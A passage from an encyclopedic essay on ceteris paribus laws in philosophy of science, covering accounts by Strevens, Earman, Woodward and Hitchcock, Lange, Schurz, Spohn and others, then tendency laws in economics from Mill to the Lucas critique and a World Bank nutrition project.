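O is the condition that M's enabling conditions hold, nothing interferes with M, and nothing reverses its effect. For instance, printing money does not cause inflation if people hide the new notes in their mattresses. Most dogs grow four legs, but a surgeon can remove one.

Scientists can fix the target without knowing how it works. In 1912 Henrietta Leavitt reported that certain stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud, a nearby galaxy, brighten and fade in a regular rhythm, and that the brighter ones take longer. Strevens gives a modern version of her law for these stars, the Cepheids:

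M = −2.81 log P − 1.43,

where M is now the star's absolute magnitude, a measure of its true brightness on which lower numbers are brighter, and P is its period in days. A Cepheid with a period of ten days has a magnitude of −4.24, which makes it about 4,000 times as bright as the sun. Leavitt did not know why the stars varied. In Strevens's view, she intended her law to cover all stars that vary for the same reason as those in her sample, and two stars do so if they have the same causal explanation. Astronomers have several times found variable stars that seemed to break such a law, and later decided that a different mechanism was at work in them. They then treated the stars as a new type and not as counterexamples.

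The hedge can therefore exclude conditions that the scientists have never heard of. Strevens imagines that biologists find a population of grey ravens and conclude that not all ravens are black. Decades later, they discover that an industrial pollutant had blocked the development of black plumage. He thinks they would say that the grey ravens had never counted against their claim, because it concerned the ravens' natural colouring. O also need not be an endless list of possible interferences, because it can specify the conditions that must hold. In the same way, a single condition about external stresses covers every disturbance of a heated bar.

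Unlike the runner's excuses, Strevens's hedge does not protect a law from every result. The law that ravens are black would have been false if biologists had discovered that ravens are naturally grey and that the black ones they first saw were ill. His account also rejects the law that spheres conduct electricity. No mechanism makes a body conduct electricity because it is round, so the law is either false or, if its author had no mechanism in mind, defective. Strevens considers Victorian doctors' claims about hysteria, a supposed illness whose symptoms had many unrelated causes, defective in this way. The kangaroo is a harder case. Someone could choose as the target a mechanism that works only when a kangaroo is standing to the right, and the law would then be true. Strevens has to say that people who make claims about what we see when we turn our heads mean ordinary vision, which shows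 us whatever happens to be there.

Strevens takes the same line about a real dispute in economics. After the Second World War, many economists believed that higher inflation goes with lower unemployment, a relation known as the Phillips curve. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together. There is a mechanism that behaves as the Phillips curve predicts, but only while people's expectations of inflation stay constant. Strevens counts the hypothesis as false because economists intended it to describe the actual post-war economies, in which expectations could easily change. This seems right, but it depends on what the economists had in mind. An economist who had always meant the mechanism with constant expectations would have been right all along, even if she said so only after the 1970s.

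So Strevens's account escapes the charge of emptiness when scientists have settled on a target before the exceptions appear and the target is a single mechanism. The second condition can fail, as with diabetes, which researchers once studied as one disease although some patients lack insulin and others do not respond to it. Strevens suggests several ways to interpret a hedged claim about diabetes and does not choose between them. He acknowledges that his account also leaves a practical problem, because scientists who do not know O may not know what their own hypothesis predicts in a given case. When the biologists found the grey ravens, for example, they could not have told whether they had refuted their claim.

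### The case for doing without hedged laws

Schiffer, Woodward, and Earman and colleagues think it is a mistake to search for the meaning of hedged laws, because no such laws exist. Earman and colleagues deny that sentences with "other things being equal" state a special kind of law, but not that such sentences are useful.

In fundamental physics, they argue, nobody needs such laws. Their distinction between a law and the conditions for applying it also covers the equations that physicists derive for particular systems. To derive an equation for a falling body, for instance, a physicist combines the laws with assumptions about the case in hand. A skydiver of mass m who meets air resistance kv² obeys

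m dv/dt = mg − kv²,

where v is her speed and k depends on her shape and the density of the air. If the physicist assumes that there is no air, the last term disappears, and the solution for someone who starts from rest is v = gt, the familiar law of free fall. After ten seconds this gives 98 metres per second, but a real skydiver levels off at roughly 55 before she opens her parachute. The formula fails because the assumption about the air was false, and it was never a law of nature that skydivers fall through a vacuum. In the terminology of Earman and colleagues, v = gt is therefore not a hedged law, because it is not a law at all. They say the same about Kepler's ellipses and the expansion of a heated bar, and they blame the wrong prediction for Cartwright's charged spheres on the assumption that the spheres have no charge.

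On the separate question of whether the laws themselves are true without exception, Earman and Roberts appeal to the aims of physicists. When physicists find exceptions to a supposed fundamental law and cannot state them in the language of the theory, they look for a new law instead of adding "other things being equal". Mercury's orbit, for example, is now evidence for a different theory of gravity. But this practice shows only that physicists want strict laws, and a believer in the patchwork view can answer that such laws may not exist.

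Earman and colleagues' main argument about the other sciences is that hedged laws cannot be tested. From "other things being equal, all Fs are Gs" and the fact that x is an F, it does not follow that x is a G, or even that x is probably a G, because other things may not be equal. To get a prediction, a scientist has to add that they are equal. If she can state this condition in a form that she can check, she can write it into the law, and she is then testing a law that needs no hedge. If she cannot, the prediction rests on an assumption that nobody can test.

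The dilemma is less decisive than it looks, because a condition can be partly testable even if nobody can state it in full. Leavitt could check whether a star came from her sample, and Strevens's biologists could look for signs of illness in the grey ravens, although neither could have written out all of O. Such evidence is partial, but it makes a hedged claim more or less likely. The argument works best against someone who says "unless something interferes" but can say nothing about what interference would look like.

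Earman and colleagues also considered whether statistics could confirm a hedged law. If researchers find that F and G go together in a large population, they have confirmed a statistical claim about that population. If they also explain why some Fs are not Gs, they have confirmed those explanations. Earman and colleagues could not see what anyone would add by saying "and what's more, other things being equal, Fs are Gs".

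They think that scientists outside fundamental physics have, in place of laws, statistical relations within particular populations and explanations of particular exceptions. Suppose an oncologist says that, other things being equal, smoking causes cancer. Asked what she means, she may answer that lung cancer is more common among smokers than non-smokers, and that compounds in tobacco smoke make normal cells cancerous at a higher rate in the laboratory. Both claims are precise, and researchers know how to test them. On one proposal, her sentence is just a short and imprecise way of expressing this information. On another, she asserts that such information exists and also signals her commitment to a research programme that explains cancer partly by smoking.

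Earman and colleagues point out an advantage of the second proposal. If the oncologist came to think that some common cause, such as a gene, makes people both smoke and develop cancer, she would withdraw her sentence without giving up any of the statistics. She could not consistently do this if the sentence only summarized them. But a simpler explanation is that she had claimed that smoking causes cancer and no longer believes it. Researchers can test that claim by finding out whether people who stop smoking become less likely to develop cancer than if they had kept smoking.

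Earman and Roberts had taken a milder view three years earlier. They described a strong sense of "other things being equal", in which a generalization is approximately true in most of the cases to which scientists intend to apply it, and scientists in that field cannot systematically produce exceptions. Statistical mechanics explains why the laws of thermodynamics meet this standard, since it implies that exceptions are extremely unlikely. In most other sciences, nobody can yet say how often the right conditions hold. Earman and Roberts suspected that the hedge in those sciences often expresses only a hope that some similar generalization is reliable.

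In the later paper, Earman and colleagues traced the belief in hedged laws to an argument with four premises:

1. The special sciences, meaning those other than fundamental physics, cannot establish strict laws.
2. A genuine science must be able to predict and explain.
3. Scientific prediction and explanation must rest on laws.
4. The special sciences are genuine sciences.

If all four are true, some laws are not strict. Earman and colleagues suspected that the third is false, but they had no theory of explanation without laws and admitted that "the way ahead is not clear". They also conceded that the philosopher Elliott Sober had found a weakness in their earlier argument for the first premise. The most developed alternative they knew of was Woodward's, which replaces hedged laws with relations that still hold when someone intervenes on the cause, at least within some range.

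## Hedged laws as stable or normal relations

In Woodward's alternative account, a relation between X and Y helps to explain Y if someone could, in principle, use it to change Y by changing X. The relation only has to hold over some range of changes, so nobody has to find the missing condition that Fodor called a completer. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I* (Woodward and Hitchcock 2003) contrasts this approach with the covering-law model.

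### Interventions and invariance

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a relation invariant if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the variables it contains. An intervention is an idealized experiment. To test the claim that changes in X cause changes in Y, an experimenter needs a process I that meets four conditions:

1. I changes the value of X, and the change is entirely due to I.
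2. According to the claim, this change in X should change Y.
3. I affects Y only through X, if it affects Y at all.
4. I is not correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

A drug trial violates the fourth condition if doctors give the drug to the healthier patients, who were more likely to recover anyway. It violates the third if the patients know who is getting the drug and hope alone helps them recover. The third condition still holds if the drug works by killing a bacterium, because the bacterium's death lies on the path from the drug to the recovery. An intervention can also be a natural event, as long as it meets the conditions.

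Woodward illustrates the test with a barometer. Low air pressure causes both storms and low readings, so readings and storms go together. But if someone fixes the needle at randomly chosen readings, storms occur as before. The relation between readings and storms is therefore not invariant, although it would survive many other changes, such as a change in the price of tea. The test also rules out the law that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity, because a copper ball hammered into a cube still conducts.

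The definition of an intervention uses causal terms, so it cannot explain causation to someone who has no causal concepts. Woodward accepts this but argues that the definition is not viciously circular, because an experimenter testing whether X causes Y needs to know about other causal relations but not about that one.

### A plant that follows an equation, up to a point

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use an equation for the height of a plant:

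Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

where X₁ is the amount of water the plant receives, X₂ is the amount of fertilizer, and U stands for unknown influences. Suppose that Y is in centimetres, that each litre of water over a ten-week season adds 2 centimetres, that each gram of fertilizer adds half a centimetre, and that U is 10 for a certain plant. With invented measurements, a gardener might find the following:

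| Water (litres) | Fertilizer (grams) | Height from the equation | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 cm | 60 cm |
| 25 | 20 | 70 cm | 71 cm |
| 25 | 40 | 80 cm | 79 cm |
| 100 | 20 | 220 cm | 15 cm (the roots rotted) |
| 20 | 400 | 250 cm | 12 cm (the fertilizer burned the roots) |
| 20, all on the last day | 20 | 60 cm | 14 cm |

In the first three rows the equation is nearly right, and the gardener can use it to grow a taller plant. It fails badly in the other three, but Hitchcock and Woodward would still say it explains the height of a plant that received 25 litres, because it correctly describes how a little more or less water would have changed that height.

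The last row shows that a relation can depend on how someone changes X as well as on the value X takes. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest replacing the total amount of water with a separate variable for each week, which would give an equation that holds under more interventions. They also consider a gardener who delivers the right amount of water with a high-pressure hose and damages the plant. This does not count as an intervention on the amount of water, because the hose also affects the plant's height through the damage. They admit that the line between these two kinds of failure is fuzzy, and think little depends on where one draws it.

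Invariance therefore comes in degrees. Woodward uses a 1944 example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined measuring how a car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. The relation may be very exact on a flat, dry road, but a hill, a headwind or a dirty spark plug would upset it. The engineering principles that govern the engine would still hold under all these changes, so they explain the car's speed more deeply. One relation is clearly more invariant than another if it holds under all the same changes and some further ones. When neither relation meets this condition, as is often the case, Woodward considers which changes matter most in the field concerned. Economists, for instance, want their account of rational choice to hold when prices and information change, but do not mind if it fails for people who have had brain surgery.

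Hitchcock and Woodward point out that in biology and the social sciences, simple relations drawn directly from data are often more accurate within their own domains than deeper theories. A gardener who never gives a plant more than 30 litres of water may do best with the simple equation.

However, the equation does not contain any information about where its range ends. The basic test for invariance is also very easy to pass, since it requires only two values of X, set by interventions, at which the relation gives the right and different values of Y. Hitchcock and Woodward illustrate the problem with an artificial version of the law of free fall. With two heights, 5 and 10 metres, it is

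h + (h − 5)(h − 10) = 4.9t²,

where h is the height in metres from which an object falls and t is the time in seconds. For 5 and 10 metres the product is zero, so the formula gives the correct times, about 1.0 and 1.4 seconds. For 7 metres it gives 0.45 seconds, when the true time is about 1.2. They therefore suggest that an explanatory relation must also hold for all values in some neighbourhood of the actual one. This excludes the artificial formula, but the neighbourhood may be small, and someone has to find its edges by experiment or from a deeper theory.

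### Lange's stable sets

Lange also explains laws by what would remain true if things were different, but he applies the test to whole sets of statements. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, he first shows why we cannot simply say that laws survive more suppositions than accidental truths do. Suppose all the wires on a table happen to be copper. If copper had been an insulator, the wires would still have been copper. So this accidental truth survives a supposition that the law "copper conducts electricity" does not.

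He therefore calls a set of truths stable if all its members would still have held under every supposition consistent with the whole set. The set must also contain everything that follows logically from its members. The laws of physics form a stable set. For example, they would still have held if someone had missed a bus this morning.

A set that includes the accidental truth that all the wires are copper but leaves out another accidental truth, such as that all the pears on a certain tree are ripe, is not stable. The supposition that either some wire was not copper or some pear was not ripe is consistent with that set, but there is no reason to think that the wires would all still have been copper in that case. The set of all truths is stable only trivially, because no false supposition is consistent with it. For Lange, the laws are the members of a stable set that does not contain every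 truth.

Lange relaxes this definition in two ways for what he calls inexact sciences. A law need only be reliable, meaning close enough to the truth for the science's purposes. Boyle's law, for example, says that the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume is constant at a given temperature. It is not exactly true of any real gas, but it is good enough for many purposes at low pressures and high temperatures. The set also has to survive only those suppositions that concern the science. His main example is the area law of island biogeography, the study of how species come to live on separate patches of habitat:

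S = cAᶻ,

where S is the number of species of a certain group on an island once arrivals and extinctions balance, A is the island's area, and c and z are positive constants for that group of species and islands. Suppose that c is 5 and z is 0.3 for the reptiles of some islands, with area in square kilometres. An island of 100 square kilometres, about the size of Montserrat in the Caribbean, should then have 20 species, and one half that size should have 16. One explanation is that larger islands support larger populations, which are less likely to die out by chance, and are also bigger targets for stray animals. The law holds only other things being equal, since a small island near the mainland may have more species than a large one far away.

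Biogeographers want to know how many species Montserrat would have if it were half as large, so the law relating species number to area has to hold under that supposition. If the earth had lacked a magnetic field, cosmic rays might have prevented life from arising, and every island would have had no species whatever its area. Lange doesn't count this against the law, because biogeographers are not concerned with what the earth would have been like in that case. Nor does the law have to hold under the supposition that many animals could navigate as well as an aeroplane, because that supposition contradicts other laws in the set, such as the law that more distant islands have fewer species.

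The area law would survive some changes that the laws of physics would not. If birds had organs that slightly weakened gravity, the law of gravitation would have been false, but small islands would still have been smaller targets. Lange concludes that the area law's necessity doesn't come from physics, and that its explanation of how many species an island has could not be reduced to a physical one. He leaves open whether island biogeography has any laws, because currents, island shapes and rare storms may matter too much for any simple formula to work.

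Lange's account depends on judgements about what would have happened, which philosophers often explain by appealing to laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he avoids this circularity by treating facts about what would have happened as basic. Critics such as Ned Hall and Heather Demarest object that such judgements vary with context. The range of suppositions also depends on a science's interests, which creates a practical difficulty. Lange says the area law does not have to cover islands where farmers keep chickens in crowded sheds. This is reasonable for studying evolution, but someone with another purpose may need to know about those islands.

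### What normally happens

An account of hedged laws should perhaps also indicate how often they hold. Invariance and stability do not settle this, because a relation can hold over a wide range of interventions even if conditions are hardly ever in that range. Completer accounts do not settle it either. They allow "other things being equal, no tyre blows out" to be a true law, since something always explains a blowout. Several philosophers have therefore read "other things being equal, As are Bs" as "As are normally Bs".

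Gerhard Schurz holds that a law of the form "As are normally Bs" implies that most As are Bs, though it gives no percentage, so researchers can test it by examining a sample. His examples include "birds can normally fly" and "governments normally try to keep their economies intact". He expects what is normal to be common because of evolution. Living things have to remain in certain states to survive, and they have mechanisms that correct disturbances. A mammal that becomes too hot, for example, may sweat or pant. These mechanisms sometimes fail, so the law has exceptions, but a kind of animal in which they usually failed would have died out. Schurz extends the argument to governments, machines and other products of cultural evolution, which people keep and copy if they work.

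The argument also explains a difference between physics and biology. Physicists derive Kepler's ellipse by leaving out everything except two masses and their attraction, and no real planet is that simple. A normal bird, by contrast, is a real bird, and its complexity enables it to fly. Reducing disturbances to zero would not turn an actual bird into an ideal one.

Ruth Millikan and others have denied that what is normal must be common. The function of a sperm cell is to fertilize an egg, but almost none do. Schurz could reply that an animal can survive without most of its sperm succeeding, so his argument never implied that they would. A more serious limitation is that the argument concerns most cases over the course of evolution, which may not resemble present ones. If poultry farming expanded until most living birds were chickens too heavy to fly, "most birds can fly" would be false, even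 though the evolutionary history of flight would be the same.

Wolfgang Spohn explains normality by what a rational person expects. He describes normal conditions as those that mostly obtain "in the small space-time region inhabited by us", and he uses ranks to represent how surprising a departure from them would be. One of his examples is Hooke's law, on which a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. A shop's spring balance might stretch by 5 centimetres for each kilogram, and its owner might rank the possibilities as follows:

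| Rank | Situation | Does 1 kg stretch the spring by 5 cm? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | The spring is sound | Yes |
| 1 (an exception) | Someone has overstretched the spring | No |
| 2 (an exception to the exception) | Someone overstretched it, and a mechanic has replaced it | Yes |

The owner should expect whatever holds in the lowest-ranked situations that fit what she knows. If she has heard nothing unusual about the balance, these have rank 0, and she expects 5 centimetres. If she learns that a customer overstretched the spring, only ranks 1 and 2 remain, and she stops expecting 5 centimetres. If she then learns that a mechanic has replaced the spring, only rank 2 remains, and she expects 5 centimetres again. She doesn't need a list of every way a spring can fail. But the ranks represent her expectations, not how often springs fail, so her expectations can be reasonable and still be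 wrong about this balance.

### Why an added premise can undo a conclusion

The owner could not change her mind as she does if her reasoning were deductive. If premises guarantee a conclusion, adding another premise does not change that. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and inferences from hedged laws lack it. From "birds can normally fly" and "Tweety is a bird" we may conclude that Tweety can fly. If we then learn that Tweety has a broken wing, we should withdraw the conclusion, although both original premises are still true.

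Suppose that 950 out of 1,000 birds can fly, and that 20 of the other 50 have broken wings. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can be 95 per cent confident that she flies. If they then learn that she has a broken wing, they know she is one of the 20, none of which can fly. The law about birds in general implies nothing about so unusual a group. Hempel would have added a proviso that nothing is wrong with the bird, whereas someone who reads the law as a claim about what is normal leaves the proviso out and treats the conclusion as provisional.

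Some inferences from hedged laws remain safe. If birds normally fly and birds normally have feathers, then birds with feathers normally fly, because having feathers does not put a bird in an unusual group. On a probabilistic reading, the chance of an exception to the conclusion is at most the sum of the chances for the premises. If 5 per cent of birds cannot fly and 3 per cent have lost their feathers, at most 8 per cent of feathered birds cannot fly. But one cannot simply chain hedged laws together, since penguins are birds and birds normally fly, but penguins do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same rules of inference between such laws are correct whether one uses high probabilities or Spohn's ranks, so logic gives no reason to prefer either account.

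### Statistical and pragmatic readings

More recent work has extended the idea that hedged laws are claims about frequencies. In 2014 John Roberts treated them as vague statements about how often something happens, and their exact content depends on the context. In the same year Robert Kowalenko proposed understanding them through multivariate regression, the statistical method that estimates the separate contributions of several factors, as in the plant equation.

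Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Minutis Rectis Laws*, gave a reason for using probabilities even when nothing interferes. The second law of thermodynamics implies that an ice cube in an isolated glass of hot water melts. But the laws governing the molecules allow a few extremely unlikely starting arrangements from which the ice grows and the water gets hotter. "Other things being equal" does not exclude these arrangements, because nothing from outside has disturbed the glass. Fenton-Glynn calls laws like the second law *minutis rectis* laws, meaning that they hold only if the details are right.

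He thinks many other laws have exceptions of both kinds. Ecologists often describe the growth of a population with the logistic equation,

dn/dt = rn(1 − n/K),

where n is the size of the population, r is its growth rate per head without competition, and K is the largest number the habitat can sustain. If r is 0.5 per year and K is 1,000, a population of 100 grows at a rate of 45 animals a year, and a population of 500 at 125. A natural disaster would break this pattern from outside. But some ways of distributing the same 500 animals over the habitat can also send the population into decline, even though there is plenty of food overall.

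This is a problem for Woodward and Hitchcock because the animals an ecologist adds to test the equation might end up in one of the bad distributions. Strictly, she cannot say that the population *would* have grown as the equation describes. Fenton-Glynn prefers to treat such laws as approximations to probabilistic laws, so that the ecologist can say it very probably would have. This keeps most of what Woodward and Hitchcock wanted, provided that the bad distributions are rare.

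Other recent proposals define laws by their usefulness. They build on David Lewis's view that laws are the regularities in the system of truths that best combines simplicity with information. Siegfried Jaag and Christian Loew (2020) argued that the best system is the one most useful to creatures with our limits. On their view, a generalization that held only in our cosmic epoch could be a law. Isaac Wilhelm (2022) added that the best system should be easy to calculate with. These proposals explain why scientists would value a law that holds only in part of the world, but anyone using the law still has to know whether she is in that part.

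### A condition that nobody has met before

The accounts differ in what someone who relies on a hedged law can expect from it:

| Account | What a user can expect | What sets the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock and Woodward | The relation holds over a range of interventions | How the system works |
| Lange | The law holds under a set of suppositions | The interests of a science and its other laws |
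| Schurz | Most As are Bs | What evolving systems need to survive |
| Spohn | An A will be a B, unless one learns otherwise | What a rational person would find surprising |

Suppose cargo ships begin to carry large numbers of lizards between islands where the area law used to hold. Small islands are then no longer hard to reach, and an island of one square kilometre, which should have five reptile species under the law, may end up with fifteen.

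On Woodward and Hitchcock's account, the law omits a variable on which the number of species depends, and biologists should add it. They can release lizards on one small island and count the species later, without waiting for the ships. None of the other accounts provides a comparable way to learn about a new condition in advance, although somebody has to think of shipping before anyone can do the experiment.

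For Lange, the area law may still be a law, because he puts deliberate human interference outside the concerns of island biogeography. But he also mentions planning nature reserves as one of the law's uses, and a planner who ignored the ships would expect the wrong number of species. Lange could reply that a science with this purpose has to take shipping into account, and that the area law then doesn't belong to a stable set for that science.

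A frequency is useful if the new cases resemble the old ones. The fact that 95 of 100 islands fitted the curve before the ships came is a poor guide to an island on a shipping route. A frequency would also mislead if someone sought out the exceptions, as a lizard smuggler might by choosing the islands with the fewest species.

On Spohn's account, a biologist who has ranked heavy shipping as an exception to the law should withdraw her prediction of five species as soon as she learns about the ships. If she has never considered shipping, her ranks do not settle what to expect, and she will go on expecting five species until she hears about the ships.

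## Tendency laws in economics

Economists used ceteris paribus laws long before philosophers of science began to argue about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Petty was probably the first to use the phrase in an English publication, in 1662. Petty supposed that new mines let a man bring two ounces of silver to London with the labour that one ounce had required. Corn would then be as cheap at ten shillings a bushel as it had been at five, "caeteris paribus". But a poor harvest in the same year would also raise the price of corn, and no economist can hold the harvest constant. Economists therefore needed to explain what such a law is worth when other things are never equal.

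### One cause at a time

Mill gave the classic account in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*, whose fifth essay first appeared in 1836. He defined political economy as the study of how people would behave if they wanted only wealth, and if only their dislike of work and their taste for expensive pleasures held them back. He added that no economist had ever been absurd enough to think that people are really like this. But he thought that when several causes act together, a scientist has to study them one at a time. Astronomers, for example, had to know the law of the force towards the sun and the law of motion along the tangent before they could explain a planet's path.

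Mill called the conclusions of political economy true "in the abstract", as the theorems of geometry are true of lines without breadth. To apply them, an economist allows for other causes. Suppose wages are higher in the next town. An economist who considers only the desire for wealth concludes that workers will move there. Many stay to be near their families, but the higher wages still attract them, and a large enough wage gap may persuade them to leave.

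Mill recommended this method because economists can seldom experiment. He wrote that to find out whether absolute kings will govern well, we can either look at how particular kings have behaved or reason from how human beings in general use power. He preferred the second approach because there are few historical cases and many causes are at work in each. He still thought direct experience was an indispensable supplement.

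In *A System of Logic*, Mill compared the study of human nature to the study of tides. Hausman (2023) explains in *Inexactness in Economic Theory* that scientists knew how the sun and moon pull on the sea, but not the laws of the minor causes or the exact shape of every coast and sea bed. Mill called a science inexact if it has laws only for the greater causes. He thought astronomy was exact because it had laws for the minor causes too. An economist can therefore state exactly what one cause tends to do without being able to predict exactly what will happen.

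Mill's view made it hard to say what would count against an economic law. In 1836 he wrote that checking a hypothesis against an actual case belongs to the application of science, not to science itself, but in the *Logic* he made such checks the last step of his method. Hausman once argued that Mill had changed his mind, but De Marchi (1986), in *Mill's Unrevised Philosophy of Economics*, found no support for this in the text or its context. Either way, an economist whose prediction fails can blame a disturbing cause.

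John Elliott Cairnes stated explicitly that economic doctrines assert only "what would or what tends to take place", and that they are true only in this sense. Alfred Marshall turned this restriction into a working procedure, in which the economist shuts inconvenient causes in "a pound called Caeteris Paribus" (a pound is an enclosure for stray animals). The economist ignores these causes for a while without assuming they are inactive, solves a small part of the problem, and later combines the partial solutions.

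What "other things being equal" covers depends on the period in question, as Marshall's example of the fish trade shows. Suppose that a cattle disease makes people buy more fish for some years. For a question about the next year or two, the economist treats the number of good boats and trained fishermen as nearly fixed. The price then rises, because only better pay will bring old boats and other sailors into the trade. For a question about a whole generation, the economist lets the numbers of boats and crews vary, and the price may fall again as builders supply more boats and newcomers take up fishing.

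### Conditions for accepting an inexact law

Hausman asks what economists mean when they assert a law that has known exceptions. He concludes that such laws either include a vague qualification or state tendencies, and he thinks the choice between these readings may matter little to working economists. One of his examples is that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa also prefers tea to cocoa. This does not seem to be a statistical law, because as far as he knows nobody has measured how often people violate it. Economic laws are also not generally true within a margin of error, since firms that fail to maximize profits do not always come close.

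The law of demand, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, holds only if other things stay the same. Economists can list some of these things, such as incomes, tastes and the prices of other goods. But they derive the law from assumptions about how people choose, such as transitive preferences, and nobody can list everything that could make those assumptions fail.

In *Mill's Deductive Method and the Assessment of Economic Hypotheses* (2023), another chapter of the same book, Hausman sets four conditions for accepting a law of this kind. It must be lawlike, reliable, refinable and excusable.

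A lawlike statement would be a law if it were true. The law of demand is lawlike, but "other things being equal, a book is a Bible" is not. The law of demand is also reliable if, in the markets economists care about, raising prices reduces sales often enough for their purposes.

A law is refinable if economists can make it more reliable by specifying its ceteris paribus clause more fully. Coffee sales may rise along with the price during a boom, contrary to the law of demand, and specifying that incomes stay the same removes this exception. Simply excluding each market where the law fails does not count as refining it.

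A law's failure is excusable only if economists can identify the reasons for it and test them elsewhere. The US Federal Reserve created huge amounts of money during and after the recession of 2008–9, but inflation stayed low. Hausman thinks economists should have been able to name the causes instead of just invoking "other things being equal". One possible cause is that banks kept much of the new money in reserve. If coffee drinkers buy more after a price rise because they expect another, their purchases should drop once they have stocked up, which economists can check.

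Some very poor households are a harder test. In an experiment that Robert Jensen and Nolan Miller published in 2008, poor families in the Chinese province of Hunan ate less rice when a subsidy made it cheaper. An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. A family needs 10 kg of food a week, has 44 yuan to spend, and buys as much meat as it can afford. Rice costs 2 yuan a kilogram and meat costs 10, so the family buys 7 kg of rice and 3 kg of meat. If rice goes up to 3 yuan, the family can afford only 2 kg of meat and has to buy 8 kg of rice.

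The usual hedge does not cover this case, because income, tastes and the price of meat have not changed. However, economists can refine the law without simply excluding poor families. The price rise also made the family poorer. If the family receives the extra 7 yuan that its old purchases now cost, it buys 7 kg of rice again. The refined law is that a price rise does not increase purchases if people receive enough money to afford what they bought before. This law follows from consistent choice and applies to both rich and poor families.

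### Socio-economic machines

Cartwright (1999), in *Ceteris paribus laws and socio-economic machines*, a chapter of *The Dappled World*, argued that economic regularities, like physical ones, depend on nomological machines, which in economics are made up of people and institutions. She opposed the view that laws are regular associations between measurable quantities, on which a law that holds only other things being equal seems incomplete.

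A sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid is a simple example. A bidder who thinks a painting is worth 100 pounds to her does best to bid exactly 100. If the highest rival bid is 80, she wins and gains 20, whereas she would have lost the painting by bidding 70. If a rival bids 110, she does not win but loses no money, whereas by bidding 120 she would have won the painting at a loss of 10. The price should therefore regularly equal the second-highest value any bidder puts on the painting. This depends on the rules, on bidders who understand them and want to gain, and on shielding. If the two keenest bidders agree beforehand that one will stay out, the regularity disappears. The philosopher Francesco Guala describes the American government's auctions of radio frequencies in the 1990s as economic machines that people had to design and test.

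Cartwright regards economic models as blueprints for machines, and a model yields exact results because its author specifies every part. She has examined a model that Christopher Pissarides published in 1992, in which unemployed workers lose skills, so firms expect less from the people they might hire and create fewer jobs. Unemployment then stays high after the original shock has passed. To derive this result, Pissarides made assumptions that no real economy meets, including that workers live for exactly two periods and that each job lasts for one.

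False assumptions are not always a defect, since physicists also ignore the air when they study gravity. Hausman reports that Cartwright and Julian Reiss call such idealizations Galilean, because they remove a disturbance and leave one tendency to act alone. Assuming that two variables are linearly related removes no disturbance, and the model's result may depend on it. An economist can find out by changing the assumption, for example by letting jobs last longer, and deriving the result again. If the result still holds after many such changes, the model is better evidence that losing skills tends to prolong unemployment in real economies. Otherwise, the model describes only an imagined economy.

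### When policy changes the relation

An auction can keep working when sellers rely on it, but other economic relations change when a government tries to use them. Robert Lucas made this argument, now called the Lucas critique, in a 1976 paper. Governments were judging policies with equations fitted to past data. Lucas pointed out that these equations reflect people's decisions, which depend on the policies they expect. A new policy can change those decisions, so the equations may no longer hold.

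One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the post-war relation between inflation and unemployment. In a simple version, firms and workers agree on wages in advance, on the basis of the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour is cheap relative to what firms earn, and they hire more people. With invented figures, this might give

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ),

where u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation, all in per cent. As long as people expect inflation of 2 per cent, this is the same as u = 6 − 0.5π. An economist could find that relation in years of data and advise the government to accept inflation of 6 per cent in order to bring unemployment down to 3 per cent.

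| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Forecast from the old relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| First year of the policy | 2% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| After people expect 6% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The policy works until people notice it. Once they do, the government would need 10 per cent inflation to get unemployment back to 3 per cent, and people would come to expect that too.

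Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already made this point about the Phillips curve in the late 1960s, and Lucas extended it to other estimated relations. Between 1969 and 1975, unemployment in the United States rose from 3.5 to 8.5 per cent, while inflation rose from about 5.5 to about 9 per cent. These figures fit the argument but don't prove it, because oil prices also rose steeply in 1973 and 1974.

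Mill's allowances do not solve the problem that Lucas raised, because they assume that a cause makes the same contribution when other causes are present, and here the policy changes the contribution itself. But in this example *unexpected* inflation still has a stable tendency to reduce unemployment. Lucas wanted economists to look for deeper relations like this, which depend on people's tastes and on technology, and to work out how people would respond to each policy. In Woodward's terms, such relations would be invariant under changes of policy.

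Tastes may not be so stable, and economists also dispute the practical importance of the critique. Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature in 1995 and found very little evidence that it had mattered in the models economists had tested. Lucas acknowledged that the old equations could still be good enough for short-term forecasts.

### From Tamil Nadu to Bangladesh

Pemberton and Cartwright blamed the failure of the nutrition programme in Bangladesh on families in which mothers did not control the food. The evaluations support part of this explanation but describe a more complicated failure. According to the evaluations, the programme gave out food and advice, but Pemberton and Cartwright wrote that it gave mothers money.

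The original project began in Tamil Nadu in 1980. Community workers weighed children, gave food to those who were malnourished, and taught mothers how to use what they already had. In 1994 evaluators at the World Bank reported that malnutrition had fallen faster than ever before in the project areas, mostly because of the project. The bank modelled its Bangladesh project on this one and approved it in 1995. The new project aimed to cut severe malnutrition among children under two by 40 per cent in the areas it covered.

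The World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005) rated the outcome "moderately unsatisfactory". Over 90 per cent of children had attended weighing sessions at least sometimes, and the project's own records showed large reductions in severe malnutrition. But surveys that compared project areas with control areas found a much smaller effect. The project met its target for half of pregnant women to gain a certain amount of weight, but the control areas met it too.

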